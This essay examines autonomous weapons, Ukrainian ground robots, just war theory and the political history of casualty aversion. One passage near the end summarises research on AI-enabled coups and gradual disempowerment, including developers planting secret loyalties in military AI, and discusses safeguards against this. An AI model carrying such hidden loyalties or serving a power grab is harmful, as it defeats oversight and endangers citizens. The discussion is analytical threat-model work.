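# Autonomous weapons and the value of soldiers' lives

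## What it means to value a soldier's life

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Land mines are a simple example, and some ship-defence guns and radar-seeking missiles are more complex ones. These weapons are part of a wider change in war, in which machines take over work that used to put soldiers in danger, though humans still control most of the machines remotely. This change affects how many soldiers an army can lose and still fight, how many deaths a government can survive politically, and the case for permitting anyone to kill a soldier at all. Each of these depends on what a soldier's life is worth, in a different sense of "worth".

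A supply run to a Ukrainian front-line position illustrates the differences. The position lies in the kill zone, the belt along the front where drones can find and hit almost anything that moves. *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (Myre, 2026) describes a band about 10 to 20 miles wide on both sides of the line, where the vast majority of casualties (soldiers killed or wounded) occur. Large trucks stop well short of the forward positions. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) explains that crews shift the load to pickups, then to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and soldiers carry it the last stretch on foot. Moving 500 kilograms this way can take up to ten people carrying 40 to 50 kilograms each, according to an estimate in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*.

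A ground robot, an uncrewed land vehicle, can make the trip instead. Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* describes one named Tarhan carrying nearly 200 kilograms of food and ammunition forward at about eight kilometres an hour, through mud, snow and darkness. An operator with the callsign Hornet steered it by camera from dozens of kilometres away. In a third version of the run, the robot would find its own way. That is still mostly a plan. Bidochko writes that most systems called "autonomous" follow set paths or avoid simple obstacles, and that operators still make the important decisions.

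### Three values of one life

Hornet told Frontliner that his life is worth "fifteen million" to the state, presumably meaning hryvnias. He estimated that losing a two-man crew with its armoured vehicle and electronic equipment would cost about fifty million, while a robot costs roughly one million. He then called a destroyed robot a piece of metal, worth nothing compared to a human life. He isn't contradicting himself, because he can estimate what a soldier's death would cost the state and still refuse to measure the worth of a life on the same scale as a machine's.

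The military value of a soldier's life is the fighting power the army loses when he dies. This depends on how hard he is to replace, which in turn depends on training, the supply of recruits and whether a machine can do his job. The political value is what the government loses through his death in votes, money, recruits and support for the war. The moral value is how much his life counts relative to the lives of comrades, civilians and enemy soldiers, and it does not fall if someone else can do his job.

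If Tarhan replaces the carriers, a soldier whose job was to carry loads becomes easier to replace, so his military value falls, at least for that job. The operator's military value rises, since the unit that runs these robots looks above all for skill in mechanics or programming. A carrier's death may well do more political damage than before, because his family can ask why he was on the path when a robot could have made the trip, and officials can no longer answer that there was no alternative. His life still matters exactly as much as it did before, relative to anyone else's. This is reasoning from the case, not a measurement of how publics react, but it shows that the three values need not rise and fall together.

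Rescue missions show the difference between valuing a soldier for his fighting power and believing the army has a duty to him. CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline* recounts an attempt to fetch one wounded soldier in which a drone hit the M113 armoured vehicle and killed its driver. Six more soldiers were injured in later missions to reach the same man. Measured only in fighting power, this is a dreadful exchange, because the man might never fight again. A commander could still defend it in military terms, since soldiers who expect rescue may fight better. But that argument justifies only so many losses, and beyond that point the army is accepting them because it believes it has a duty to him.

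Governments can also respond to the political pressure a soldier's death creates by repairing only the army's capacity to fight, without addressing the moral question. *Cannon Fodder, or a Soldier's Right to Life* (2023) examines the deaths of American service members caused by poor training or bad equipment. When Congress holds hearings after such deaths, it focuses on military readiness and neglects what the government owed the dead as a matter of right.

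### Who leaves the danger, and who still decides

Military machines becoming more autonomous and soldiers becoming safer are two separate changes, and they happen at different points. Soldiers therefore don't get steadily safer as machines become more autonomous.

The first comes with remote control. A remotely controlled drone is an uncrewed aircraft, vehicle or boat whose attacks a human directs from a distance. The operator sees a target through the camera, decides to attack it and steers the drone until it hits. The operator is away from the fighting but still makes the whole decision. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that operating ground robots remotely does not drastically cut the number of people an army needs, but the operator survives when the enemy destroys the robot. Other people are still exposed. The soldiers who unloaded Tarhan from its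 trailer wore helmets and body armour and worked fast because a Russian drone could strike at any moment.

A further step is automatic guidance in the last seconds of flight. The operator marks a target on the screen, and software tracks it and steers the final stretch, even if the radio link breaks. This adds little to the operator's safety, since he was already far away, but mainly improves the chance of a hit. The operator still chooses the target, although nobody can call off the attack once the link is gone. Long-range air combat has worked on a similar principle for decades. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, gives the example of the AMRAAM, an American "fire and forget" missile. The pilot decides to launch, usually based on radar data about an aircraft beyond visual range, and the missile then uses its own radar to find it. Under the US Defense Department's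 2012 definitions, weapons counted as "semiautonomous" if they were meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator had selected.

The second change comes when the weapon selects the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes how this works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar signals, and it strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike, and probably won't know them in advance. This process doesn't require artificial intelligence, which is why the ICRC counts mines as "unsophisticated"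 autonomous weapons. A weapon that only navigates for itself, or locks on to a target that someone has already picked, is not an autonomous weapon under this definition. Neither is a supply robot that drives itself to the trench, because it doesn't attack anything.

Saying that a weapon "selects" a target means that a sensor reading matches a target profile. A human still decides to launch, but the decision is no longer "hit this vehicle now" but something like "hit whatever fits this description, in this area, for the next two hours".

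In existing weapons, removing soldiers from danger and letting a machine choose targets do not always go together. Many warships carry close-in guns against incoming missiles. Horowitz writes that when too many missiles arrive for a human to handle, the operator switches on an automatic mode in which the computer picks targets and fires, while the human keeps an override switch. The human no longer chooses each target but is still aboard the ship under attack. The operator of a remotely controlled drone is out of danger but still chooses the targets. The Israeli Harpy makes both changes. It is a cruise missile that loiters over an area until it detects a certain type of radar, then destroys it, whether the radar is on a military base or on top of a school.

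Most of the gain in safety comes with remote control, so someone who defends autonomous weapons on the ground that they save the user's soldiers has to explain what autonomy adds. If jamming cuts the link and the alternative is to send a person, autonomy does save someone from danger. It also saves labour. Each additional drone generally needs another operator today, Bidochko notes, and software that let one person supervise several would help an army short of people. But saving labour is a military benefit, and it would exist even if no operator were ever at risk.

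For now, the extra step is rare. Bidochko reports an estimate by the head of Ark Robotics that no more than 1 percent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Any such figure depends on the definition of autonomy, which states still dispute. Horowitz points out that if homing munitions count as selecting their targets, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War.

### The rules for war and for killing in it

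Just war theory is about when war, and killing in war, can be justified. It has two parts. *Jus ad bellum* concerns the decision to go to war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* lists its usual conditions: a just cause, a legitimate authority, the right intention, a reasonable prospect of success, proportionality (the good the war achieves must outweigh the harm) and last resort. *Jus in bello* concerns how armies fight, whoever started the war. Its main principles are distinction, proportionality and necessity, and the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, has its own versions of all three.

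Distinction (philosophers often say "discrimination") requires attackers to tell soldiers from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to aim only at the military ones. The legal test for people depends mostly on their status. Blum (2010), in *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers*, explains that an enemy may kill soldiers who are asleep in barracks, swimming in a lake or retreating, whether they are volunteers or conscripts, riflemen or clerks. The exceptions are medics, chaplains, civil defence personnel and anyone *hors de combat* ("outside the fight") through surrender, capture or incapacitating injury. The test for objects is more careful, because an attacker must consider whether the particular object contributes to military action and whether destroying it brings a definite advantage. A soldier who works as a guide at the Smithsonian museum is therefore a lawful target,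 even though a tank on display there is not.

This has an odd result for the supply run. Tarhan becomes a target because it is carrying supplies, while the soldier it replaces was a target because he is a soldier, and would still have been a target on the way back with an empty pack.

In the conduct of fighting, proportionality protects only civilians. An attack is disproportionate if the foreseeable harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Enemy soldiers' deaths do not count as part of that harm, and Blum observes that lawyers have generally treated them as a central part of the advantage. Proportionality in the decision to go to war is broader because it weighs all the harm of the war against the good. A soldier's death can therefore count against starting a war but not against any single attack.

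Lawyers and philosophers use "necessity" differently. In moral philosophy it means using the least harmful means that will work. If you could stop an attacker by knocking her out, you may not kill her. In the law of war, military necessity permits whatever lawful force is needed to defeat the enemy quickly and with little loss to one's own side, with no duty to capture an enemy soldier when killing him is easier. Blum wants to bring the law closer to the moral idea. She proposes sparing soldiers who pose no real threat, and capturing or disabling others rather than killing them wherever feasible. She takes seriously the objection that a rule based on threat is harder to apply under fire than one based on status. She replies that advanced armies already spend heavily on telling individual fighters from civilians, and could use the same technology to tell dangerous soldiers from harmless ones.

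The human decision matters most to the targeted soldier under the exception for those *hors de combat*, because someone has to notice that he has dropped his weapon or can no longer stand. The ICRC argues that a person's status can change quickly between activation and strike, that a general target profile cannot account for the variety of human behaviour, and that using autonomous weapons against people is therefore difficult, if not impossible, to reconcile with the principle of distinction. However, human soldiers also kill people they should have spared, out of rage, revenge or exhaustion, and Horowitz cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin among those who think machines might do so less often. That would reduce killings committed in anger, but it would not protect a surrendering soldier whose gesture the sensors cannot recognise.

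### Why soldiers may be killed at all

On the traditional view, everyone starts with a right not to be attacked, and soldiers lose it because they endanger others. In this tradition, "innocent" means "currently harmless", not blameless. The phrase is the philosopher Thomas Nagel's, quoted in *The Ethics of Killing in War* (McMahan, 2006). Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the standard modern statement of the view, wrote that a soldier has "allowed himself to be made into a dangerous man". Philosophers call a person liable to attack if he has lost the right not to be attacked through his own conduct, so that attacking him does him no wrong.

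If soldiers are liable to be killed because they endanger others, it doesn't matter whether their cause is just. An invader's soldiers and the defenders endanger each other, so each side may kill the other. The view that soldiers on both sides of a war have the same right to kill each other is called the moral equality of combatants. It fits the law, which doesn't punish soldiers merely for fighting on the wrong side.

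It has also been heavily criticised. Lazar (2017), in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, writes that the revisionist school led by Jeff McMahan has "radically undermined" Walzer's defence. McMahan asks us to imagine a villain who attacks you without excuse. When you fight back, you threaten his life, but almost nobody thinks this gives him a right to kill you in self-defence. So posing a threat is not enough to make someone liable to be killed, and a soldier who defends his country against aggression has done nothing to lose his rights. Walzer had seen the difficulty, since he agreed that a bank robber may not shoot a guard in self-defence. He replied that states coerce and deceive their soldiers into fighting, so the war is not the soldiers' crime. McMahan answers that this may excuse soldiers for fighting but does not make it permissible.

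Revisionists hold that responsibility for an unjust war makes people liable to be killed, but many civilians who vote, pay taxes and work in war industries share some of that responsibility, and many frightened conscripts bear very little. A low threshold for liability would make civilians legitimate targets, while a high one would rule out attacking much of the enemy army. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "responsibility dilemma". Some defenders of equality between soldiers argue for it as a rule that limits the damage of war, since nearly every army believes its cause is just. That is a good reason to keep the law as it is, but a weaker reason to think that a soldier killed defending against an unjust attack was not wronged.

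Remote control raises a separate problem for the traditional answer. A Russian infantryman who meets an armed robot can destroy it, but he cannot reach an operator dozens of kilometres behind it. He would not be liable to be killed if liability required a threat to his killer, but few people reason that narrowly. McMahan notes that most would accept killing ten enemy soldiers, or even a hundred, to save one of their own, partly because enemy soldiers also threaten the aims of the war. On that wider view, the infantryman is still a threat to other Ukrainians and to what they are fighting for, though hardly to the operator.

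## Why governments counted their soldiers' deaths, 1795 to 1999

Governments have reasons to keep their soldiers alive that don't depend on the ethics of killing enemy soldiers. Immanuel Kant gave the best-known one in *On Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that if a state needs its citizens' consent to go to war, they will think very carefully before giving it, because they would have to fight, pay for the war out of their own property, repair the damage and carry a debt that spoils the peace afterwards. A ruler who owns the state keeps his dinners, hunting and palaces however the war goes, so he can start one for petty reasons, "as if it were a sort of pleasant outing".

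Kant's argument requires that the same people bear the burdens of war and have a say in whether to fight. Under despotism, the people who bear the burdens have no say. Kant also saw that a state could lift those burdens, at least for a while. He wanted to ban borrowing for war because credit made fighting too easy, and he suspected that money was a more reliable instrument of war than armies or alliances. He objected to standing armies too, partly because paying men to kill or be killed seemed to use them as machines in the hands of the state. He did not object to citizens training voluntarily to defend their country.

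Death in battle is only one of the burdens on Kant's list, and he doesn't say how much of the citizens' caution depends on it. He also had no way to measure that caution. Researchers could later use opinion polls to check at least part of his argument.

### What casualties did to support in Korea and Vietnam

The political scientist John Mueller collected polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars and compared support for each war with total American casualties up to that point. His 1971 article is the starting point for research on casualty aversion, which is the fall in support for a war, or in leaders' willingness to fight it, as their own side's deaths rise. Janda's *Multiple Regression & Log Transformations* reproduces the main results. Each time casualties grew tenfold, support fell by 14.9 percentage points for Korea and 15.8 for Vietnam.

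Mueller's equation for Vietnam is: support in percent = 121.68 − 15.76 × log₁₀(casualties). The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, the logarithm of 10,000 is 4, and so on. His equations for the two wars give these results:

| American casualties so far | Predicted support, Korea | Predicted support, Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 55% | 59% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 43% |

Early casualties reduce support for a war more than later ones. In the Vietnam equation, an increase from 1,000 to 2,000 casualties lowers support by almost five points, while an increase from 100,000 to 101,000 lowers it by less than a tenth of a point. Mueller's explanation was that people with serious misgivings abandon a war quickly, and the remaining supporters are much harder to dissuade.

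However, the equation does not work for a war with almost no casualties. It predicts support above 100 percent when there are fewer than about 24 casualties, and it is undefined at zero. Mueller was studying two large wars fought partly by conscripts, and his curve does not show how the public would judge a war in which only machines were at risk.

Casualties may not explain all of the fall in support. Mueller acknowledged that anything that kept rising during the wars, including the number of months they had lasted, would match the fall reasonably well. He preferred the logarithm of casualties because it fitted best and made the two wars look alike. Support also depended heavily on how the polls were worded. A Korean War question that mentioned sending troops "to stop the Communist invasion of South Korea" drew about 15 points more support than a plain question about whether the war was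 a mistake, which is as much difference as a tenfold change in casualties made.

Gartner and Segura (1998), in *War, casualties, and public opinion*, reanalysed Mueller's own data and found that he had put too much weight on the running total of casualties. Recent casualties also mattered, especially when losses were accelerating. This makes sense because a running total can only rise, while people's view of a war can improve after a few quiet months. Gartner and Segura (2021), in *Conflict Dynamics across Space and Time*, added geography and found that casualties broken down by date and home town explained opinion better than the national total did. They interpret this to mean that people use the losses they know about to estimate the whole war's eventual toll, and rely on them most early on, before their expectations become fixed.

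That is still fairly close to Kant's careful citizen, but the evidence from Iraq fits him less well. *When War Hits Home* found that local deaths reduced support for the Iraq War more than national deaths did, but the effect faded quickly. People who followed the news closely reacted least to new information about losses. If citizens were keeping a running total of the war's losses, each death should have a lasting effect on their support. What they hear about also matters. Althaus (2014) compared coverage of five wars and found that a tendency to minimise the human toll had changed little in a century.

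### Success, stakes and the retreat from Somalia

People also judge soldiers' deaths by what they expect the war to achieve. *Success Matters* (Reifler, Gelpi and Feaver, 2006) used American opinion on Iraq to argue that tolerance for military deaths depends on whether people think the war was right and whether they think it will succeed. Each belief changes the effect of the other, but expected success matters most.

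Vietnam offers some support for this. More than 10,000 Americans had died there before the Tet Offensive, the wave of communist attacks across South Vietnam in early 1968. An article on the History News Network reports that a clear majority still wanted to continue or escalate the war. The media then portrayed Tet as a major defeat, and by Gelpi and Feaver's estimate the effect of casualties on support tripled. Sidman and Norpoth (2012) re-examined the Korean and Vietnam wars using longer series of polls and rare surveys on the chances of victory, and also found that the prospect of victory affected support.

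It is hard to separate success from casualties, though, because people judge how a war is going partly by how many soldiers are dying. Reifler and his co-authors had also divided the Iraq War into three phases and measured casualties separately in each, which Louis Klarevas, in *Casualties and Polls*, thought artificial. Mueller saw his old pattern again in Iraq. In a passage quoted in Bet On It's *Mueller on Iraq*, he noted that support eroded much faster than in Korea or Vietnam, although there had been only about 1,500 combat deaths by early 2005. So even if the curve had a similar shape, the same number of deaths did not reduce support by the same amount in every war.

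Somalia is a poor example of a public that cannot bear casualties, though it became the standard one. President George H. W. Bush sent troops there in December 1992 to protect famine relief. On 3 and 4 October 1993, 18 American servicemen died in a firefight in Mogadishu, and within days President Clinton agreed with congressional leaders to withdraw by the end of March 1994. But most of the fall in public support came before the firefight, as Eric Larson and Bogdan Savych show in a 2005 study for RAND.

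About three in four Americans backed the operation at the start. Support dropped to between 50 and 60 percent after the mission grew from feeding people to rebuilding the state, and to about 40 percent by September 1993, as security worsened and Congress turned against it. The firefight and the criticism that followed lowered support by perhaps another five to ten points. A poll that ABC News finished just as the fighting began found 58 percent for pulling out and 31 percent for staying. On 5 October, the day after the battle ended, the figures were 64 and 28 percent.

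Casualties still mattered in Somalia, because most people thought the United States had little at stake there. Larson and Savych conclude that in the peace operations of the 1990s the public cared more about avoiding casualties than about avoiding defeat. They contrast this with November 2003, when 16 Americans died in a helicopter shot down over Iraq but a majority still supported the mission, because more people believed that Iraq was important. The finding that success matters most therefore seems to apply best to wars that people consider worth fighting. In a war over something minor, a government gains more politically by keeping its soldiers out of danger than by promising to win. Critics of autonomous weapons later built on this possibility when they argued that weapons which spare a state's own soldiers make it more willing to go to war, which is known as the threshold argument.

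Many leaders concluded from cases like Somalia that Americans would rarely tolerate large numbers of casualties. According to the History News Network, 78 percent of the military officers in one survey, and nearly the same share of civilian leaders, agreed. General Hugh Shelton, a chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Clinton, proposed a "Dover Test" of whether the public was ready to see coffins arrive at Dover Air Force Base. Leaders who believe the public won't tolerate heavy casualties will protect their soldiers even if the public would accept more deaths than they think.

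Presidents have still often gone to war without majority support, as Larson and Savych note, but public opinion has a clearer effect on how they fight. More than half of Americans supported an air war in Kosovo, but only about four in ten supported using ground troops in combat. This restraint did not extend to the people on the other side. Mueller (2000), in *Public Opinion as a Constraint on U.S. Foreign Policy*, found Americans extremely sensitive to their own casualties and "remarkably insensitive" to foreign ones, including the deaths of innocent civilians.

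### Smaller families and "post-heroic" war

The strategist Edward Luttwak attributed the reluctance to accept casualties to family size rather than politics. In The Moscow Times' *A Great Power Vacuum*, he argued that past great powers could accept heavy losses because families were large and often lost children to disease. A family with two or three children, all expected to survive, has more emotionally invested in each. Luttwak called the result "post-heroic" warfare. He concluded that no rich country with a low birth rate could still act as a great power, because a great power has to fight wars it could have avoided.

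His remedies relied on foreign recruits rather than machines. The United States could recruit whole units abroad, as Britain did with the Gurkhas of Nepal, or copy the French Foreign Legion and offer citizenship to foreign volunteers. Either way, he wrote, the political responsibility for casualties would shrink. An army can lose just as many soldiers with less political consequence if the families of the dead cannot vote. Two centuries earlier, Kant had condemned something close to this, the practice of states hiring out their soldiers to fight in other states' quarrels.

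Family size cannot explain much of what the polls show, however. American families did not become much larger between 1993 and 2001, yet the public backed ground troops in Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Larson and Savych put average support close to the eight in ten typical of the Second World War. Ukraine fought Russia's full-scale invasion even though it had one of the lowest birth rates in the world beforehand. Luttwak could answer that he was writing about wars of choice, and that a country under attack is different. But then most of the difference comes from what people think is at stake, and family size can at best explain why they demand such good reasons for going to war.

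### Rulers who don't need consent

Luttwak thought his theory also applied to dictatorships. He wrote that Soviet commanders in Afghanistan were under intense pressure from Moscow to avoid casualties because the public was outraged. In a later UnHerd article, he noted that the Soviet Union left Afghanistan in 1989 after losing 14,453 soldiers in almost a decade, and claimed that Vladimir Putin held back conscripts and reservists in 2022 because he feared how Russia's mothers would react.

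Neither case is quite as clear as he suggests. By 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev had loosened censorship and wanted better relations with the West, so we can learn little from the withdrawal about the most closed autocracies. Putin did order a partial mobilisation in September 2022, of 300,000 reservists, according to Russia's defence minister. He avoided a general call-up, which suggests he saw some political danger in it, but it would also have taken a great many workers out of the economy.

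In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Jessica Weeks compared authoritarian governments and found that civilian regimes whose elites could remove the leader were about as cautious as democracies in starting conflicts. Leaders who personally controlled the army and the security services were much more aggressive. On this account, autocrats are restrained by other powerful people, who may care more about defeat, expense or their own positions than about dead infantrymen.

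An autocrat may even prefer an army that uses up men. A reviewer in a roundtable from ISSF, the International Security Studies Forum, argued that where the rich and well-connected choose the government, they can tax the poor or force them into the army, which gives them a strong incentive to favour labour over expensive equipment. In a democracy, the majority has the opposite incentive.

### Voters who prefer machines

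Jonathan Caverley used that incentive to turn Kant's argument against democracies. His *Democratic Militarism* (2014) begins with an assumption that Kant's followers usually leave unstated, that the voters who approve a war also pay for it. In a rich democracy with a volunteer army and expensive weapons, the average voter may pay very little. He probably won't fight, and if incomes are unequal, richer people will pay most of the taxes. In an interview for *Does Rising Inequality Make a Democracy More Warlike?* (Holland, 2014), Caverley called going to war in such a country an exercise in "check-writing".

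Suppose a country has three voters, with incomes of 20, 40 and 240. A war costs 30, and a flat 10 percent tax pays for it, so they pay 2, 4 and 24. Each thinks winning is worth 6. Together they would pay 30 for something worth 18, but the two poorer voters each come out ahead and can outvote the third. If the country fights with conscripts instead, and the burden falls equally, at 10 each, nobody wants the war. Economists call the first situation moral hazard, because the people deciding can take a risk that mostly falls on someone else.

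The only change in this example is who pays for the war, so Caverley thinks democracies can have some of the incentives that Kant found in despots, though perhaps not as strongly. It also means we should expect voters to want their armies to replace soldiers with machines even when this makes the army less effective. In *The Myth of Military Myopia*, Caverley (2009) argues that the United States relied on firepower in Vietnam, though it worked badly against guerrillas, because voters accepted a lower chance of winning in return for a cheaper war. The usual account instead blames the army's habits and culture. A follow-up, *Explaining U.S. Military Strategy in Vietnam*, cites evidence of what President Johnson and his civilian aides knew about the strategy's political and military merits when they chose it.

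This is not easy to reconcile with the claim that success matters most. If success mattered most, voters should insist on whatever way of fighting works best. Both claims can be true if voters demand success mainly when soldiers are dying for it, and accept poor results when the war affects them little. Voters would then tolerate a long, inconclusive war fought at low risk to soldiers, although they eventually stopped tolerating the war in Vietnam.

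Caverley has tested the theory beyond Vietnam. *The Political Economy of Democratic Militarism* uses opinion surveys from several democracies, including Israel, and reports that people's relative wealth affects their attitudes as he predicted. The theory's claim that the rich pay for wars is weaker. The United States cut taxes in 2003, the year it invaded Iraq, and borrowed to pay for the war. Borrowing, which Kant wanted to outlaw as a way to fund wars, also makes a war feel cheap to the average voter, but it does so by passing the cost to later taxpayers.

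### When rulers needed soldiers in large numbers

Soldiers' deaths mattered to rulers because somebody might withdraw support over them. Soldiers also had more direct leverage over their rulers, who could not fight without them. Political Violence at a Glance's *Democracy and Militarism* connects Caverley's theory with work by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage on war and taxation. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Scheve and Stasavage argue that governments taxed the wealthy heavily in the twentieth century largely because they had conscripted everyone else. When ordinary men were risking their lives, it was hard to justify not asking the rich for at least their money. An army of machines weakens this case for taxing the rich because fewer people risk their lives.

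The sociologist Stanislav Andreski had made a broader version of the argument in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). He introduced the military participation ratio, the share of the population that a state uses for military purposes. During the First World War, France mobilised roughly 8 million men, a fifth of its population of about 40 million. The United States today has about 1.3 million people on active duty, or 0.4 percent of its population of some 340 million. Andreski thought a high ratio tends to make societies more equal, because rulers have to keep the goodwill of the people they depend on. Where a few well-equipped specialists decide battles, as armoured knights once did, they can dominate everyone else.

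John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth, in *Forged Through Fire* (2017), apply similar reasoning to voting rights. Athens relied on poor citizens to row its warships, and those citizens could vote. Later European monarchs often needed money more than men, so they bargained with the wealthy, giving them parliaments and secure property rights. Most ordinary men got the vote only once states needed them in huge armies. Britain's 1918 reform gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and men who had served in the First World War could vote from 19. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, after a campaign with the slogan "old enough to fight, old enough to vote".

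There are many exceptions to the link between military service and political rights. Prussia introduced conscription in 1814, but until 1918 it weighted votes by the taxes people paid. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union raised some of the largest armies in history without giving their soldiers any real political power. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a mass war, while Switzerland, where nearly every man did military service, didn't do so until 1971. Military need gave people bargaining power, but they could use it only if they also had unions, parties or a credible threat of revolt.

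This bargaining power also did little to keep soldiers alive. The governments of 1914 to 1918 needed soldiers more than almost any governments before them, yet millions of their soldiers died. Most of what those governments gave in return, such as votes and pensions, went to the survivors. A state can value its soldiers highly as a group and still readily sacrifice individual soldiers, as long as it can replace them.

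If the bargain depends on mass armies, it matters why states had them. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), by Massimiliano Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. It found that the railway, which let states move and feed far larger forces, brought a bigger change than the French Revolution. It found little evidence that the Revolution was a turning point, although a common view is that it created the mass army by turning subjects into citizens who would fight for their nation. In the late twentieth century, long before anyone could build a useful ground robot, technology for delivering explosives precisely from a distance reduced the need for huge numbers of soldiers. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States stopped in 1973.

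### A ruler who no longer needs soldiers

In 2025 two groups of AI researchers asked what would happen if that need disappeared. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. Citizens pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the army, and they can slow down or refuse. If AI systems did this work, a government could raise revenue and defend itself without its people's cooperation. It would have less reason to look after them, and they would have fewer ways to make it do so. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each ministry or army could replace people for sensible reasons, such as saving money or lives, and each replacement would reduce citizens' leverage.

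*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about a faster and more deliberate threat. Nobody can seize a state alone, so a plotter has to recruit soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse or warn someone. AI systems could replace these people, and the paper describes several ways this could enable a coup. A head of state might have military systems built to obey him personally. Developers might hide a secret loyalty in systems that the army later buys, or a small group might have sole access to AI capable of planning the takeover.

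Human soldiers have been an unreliable safeguard against coups and repression. In August 1991 the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed. In Beijing two years earlier, soldiers had fired on protesters. Still, a plotter can't be sure in advance that his soldiers will obey. That uncertainty is a protection, and obedient machines would remove it because he could test them beforehand.

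The history of the last fifty years fits poorly with the argument about citizens' leverage. Mass armies shrank from the 1970s onwards, but voters in the established democracies kept their rights, and the number of democracies rose sharply before the century ended. If governments stayed democratic because they needed infantry, more of them should have abandoned democracy once they needed less of it. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that those governments still needed workers and taxpayers, and that AI could remove this dependence as well. That is a fair answer, but it means that automating the army alone would not end citizens' leverage, and that most of the danger would come from automating the economy.

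Armies that use machines also still need many people. RAND noted that operating Ukraine's ground robots remotely does not drastically cut the number of people an army needs, and somebody has to build, repair and supply them too. For now, bargaining power moves from riflemen to technicians, who can also refuse to work. But a ruler can more easily pay a small, skilled group well and keep it loyal, much as with Andreski's knights.

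These objections weaken the coup argument less, because a coup takes far fewer forces than a war. A ruler could keep a large human army at the border and still use a small automated force to hold the capital. Davidson and his co-authors propose designing military AI to refuse unlawful orders, having outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and ensuring that no one person controls it. A machine that reliably refused to take part in a coup would be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. But the people best placed to build in such refusals, or leave them out, work for the government the refusals are meant to restrain.

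## Wars without losses on one side, and whether killing requires shared risk, 1999 to 2020

The Russian infantryman who can destroy an armed robot but cannot reach its operator is in much the same position as a Yugoslav soldier in the spring of 1999. NATO aircraft bombed the Yugoslav army for 78 days, and its soldiers could do almost nothing to the crews. NATO won without losing anyone to enemy fire, and philosophers began to ask what had given it the right to kill soldiers who posed so little danger to its own.

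### An air war from 15,000 feet

Kosovo was then a province of Serbia, which was part of Yugoslavia, and most of its people were ethnic Albanians. Yugoslav forces were fighting Albanian rebels there and had driven many civilians from their homes. NATO began bombing on 24 March 1999 to make President Slobodan Milošević withdraw his troops, and stopped on 10 June, once they had started to leave. Its aircraft flew about 38,000 sorties. Yugoslav air defences shot down two American jets, but rescue teams recovered both pilots. Two American helicopter crewmen died in a training accident in Albania. In *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, the political scientist Sebastian Kaempf calls Kosovo the first war in which the American military had no combat casualties.

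For the first weeks of the 1999 Kosovo air campaign, most NATO pilots stayed above 15,000 feet (about 4,600 metres), out of reach of shoulder-fired missiles and light anti-aircraft guns. On 14 April, American pilots near the town of Gjakova mistook a column of refugees, many of them on tractors, for a military convoy and killed about 70 people. NATO then let the pilots who identified targets fly as low as about 5,000 feet. Olsthoorn notes in *Killing from a Safe Distance* (2022) that roughly 35 percent of the bombs and missiles were "smart", and cites the military ethicist Martin Cook, who said that flying lower would have made the bombing even more precise but more dangerous for the crews.

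Human Rights Watch investigated NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia and counted about 500 civilian deaths in 90 incidents. The Yugoslav government claimed that NATO had killed at least 1,200 civilians and perhaps as many as 5,000. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia concluded that flying too high for the enemy to hit was not inherently unlawful, provided that crews took practicable steps to tell military targets from civilian ones.

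One-sided killing in war is older than NATO. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with Maxim machine guns killed about 11,000 men and lost 48. Such a large difference between two sides' casualties in the same fighting is called an extreme casualty asymmetry. Kaempf argues that hardly anyone then asked whether killing required shared risk, because Europeans did not apply their rules of war to people they considered savages. By 1999 those rules covered everyone, and NATO said it was fighting for human rights.

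The writer Michael Ignatieff supported the intervention, but in *Virtual War* (2000) he argued that soldiers had always fought under a tacit contract of roughly equal risk. He thought that once one side can kill with impunity, the contract no longer holds and the war becomes a "turkey shoot". He also worried that citizens who watched the bombing on television, while none of their own soldiers died, would do little to restrain it.

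Michael Walzer also thought NATO had a just cause. He objected that its leaders had ruled out ground troops when aircraft could do little to stop Yugoslav forces from driving Albanians out of Kosovo. Those forces drove out more than 800,000, most of them after the bombing began. That summer he wrote in the magazine *Dissent* that leaders should try to reduce the danger to their soldiers, but could not treat other people's lives as expendable and their own soldiers' lives as not. He did not think killing from safety was always wrong, and wrote in a 2002 essay that just war theory has no principle against fighting at a distance, as long as soldiers can aim accurately at military targets.

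In Olsthoorn's summary, the sociologist Martin Shaw argues that Western armies protect their own soldiers by fighting in ways that put more local civilians in danger, which he calls "risk transfer". More accurate bombing would address much of Shaw's objection and ground troops would address most of Walzer's, but only danger to NATO's own forces would address Ignatieff's.

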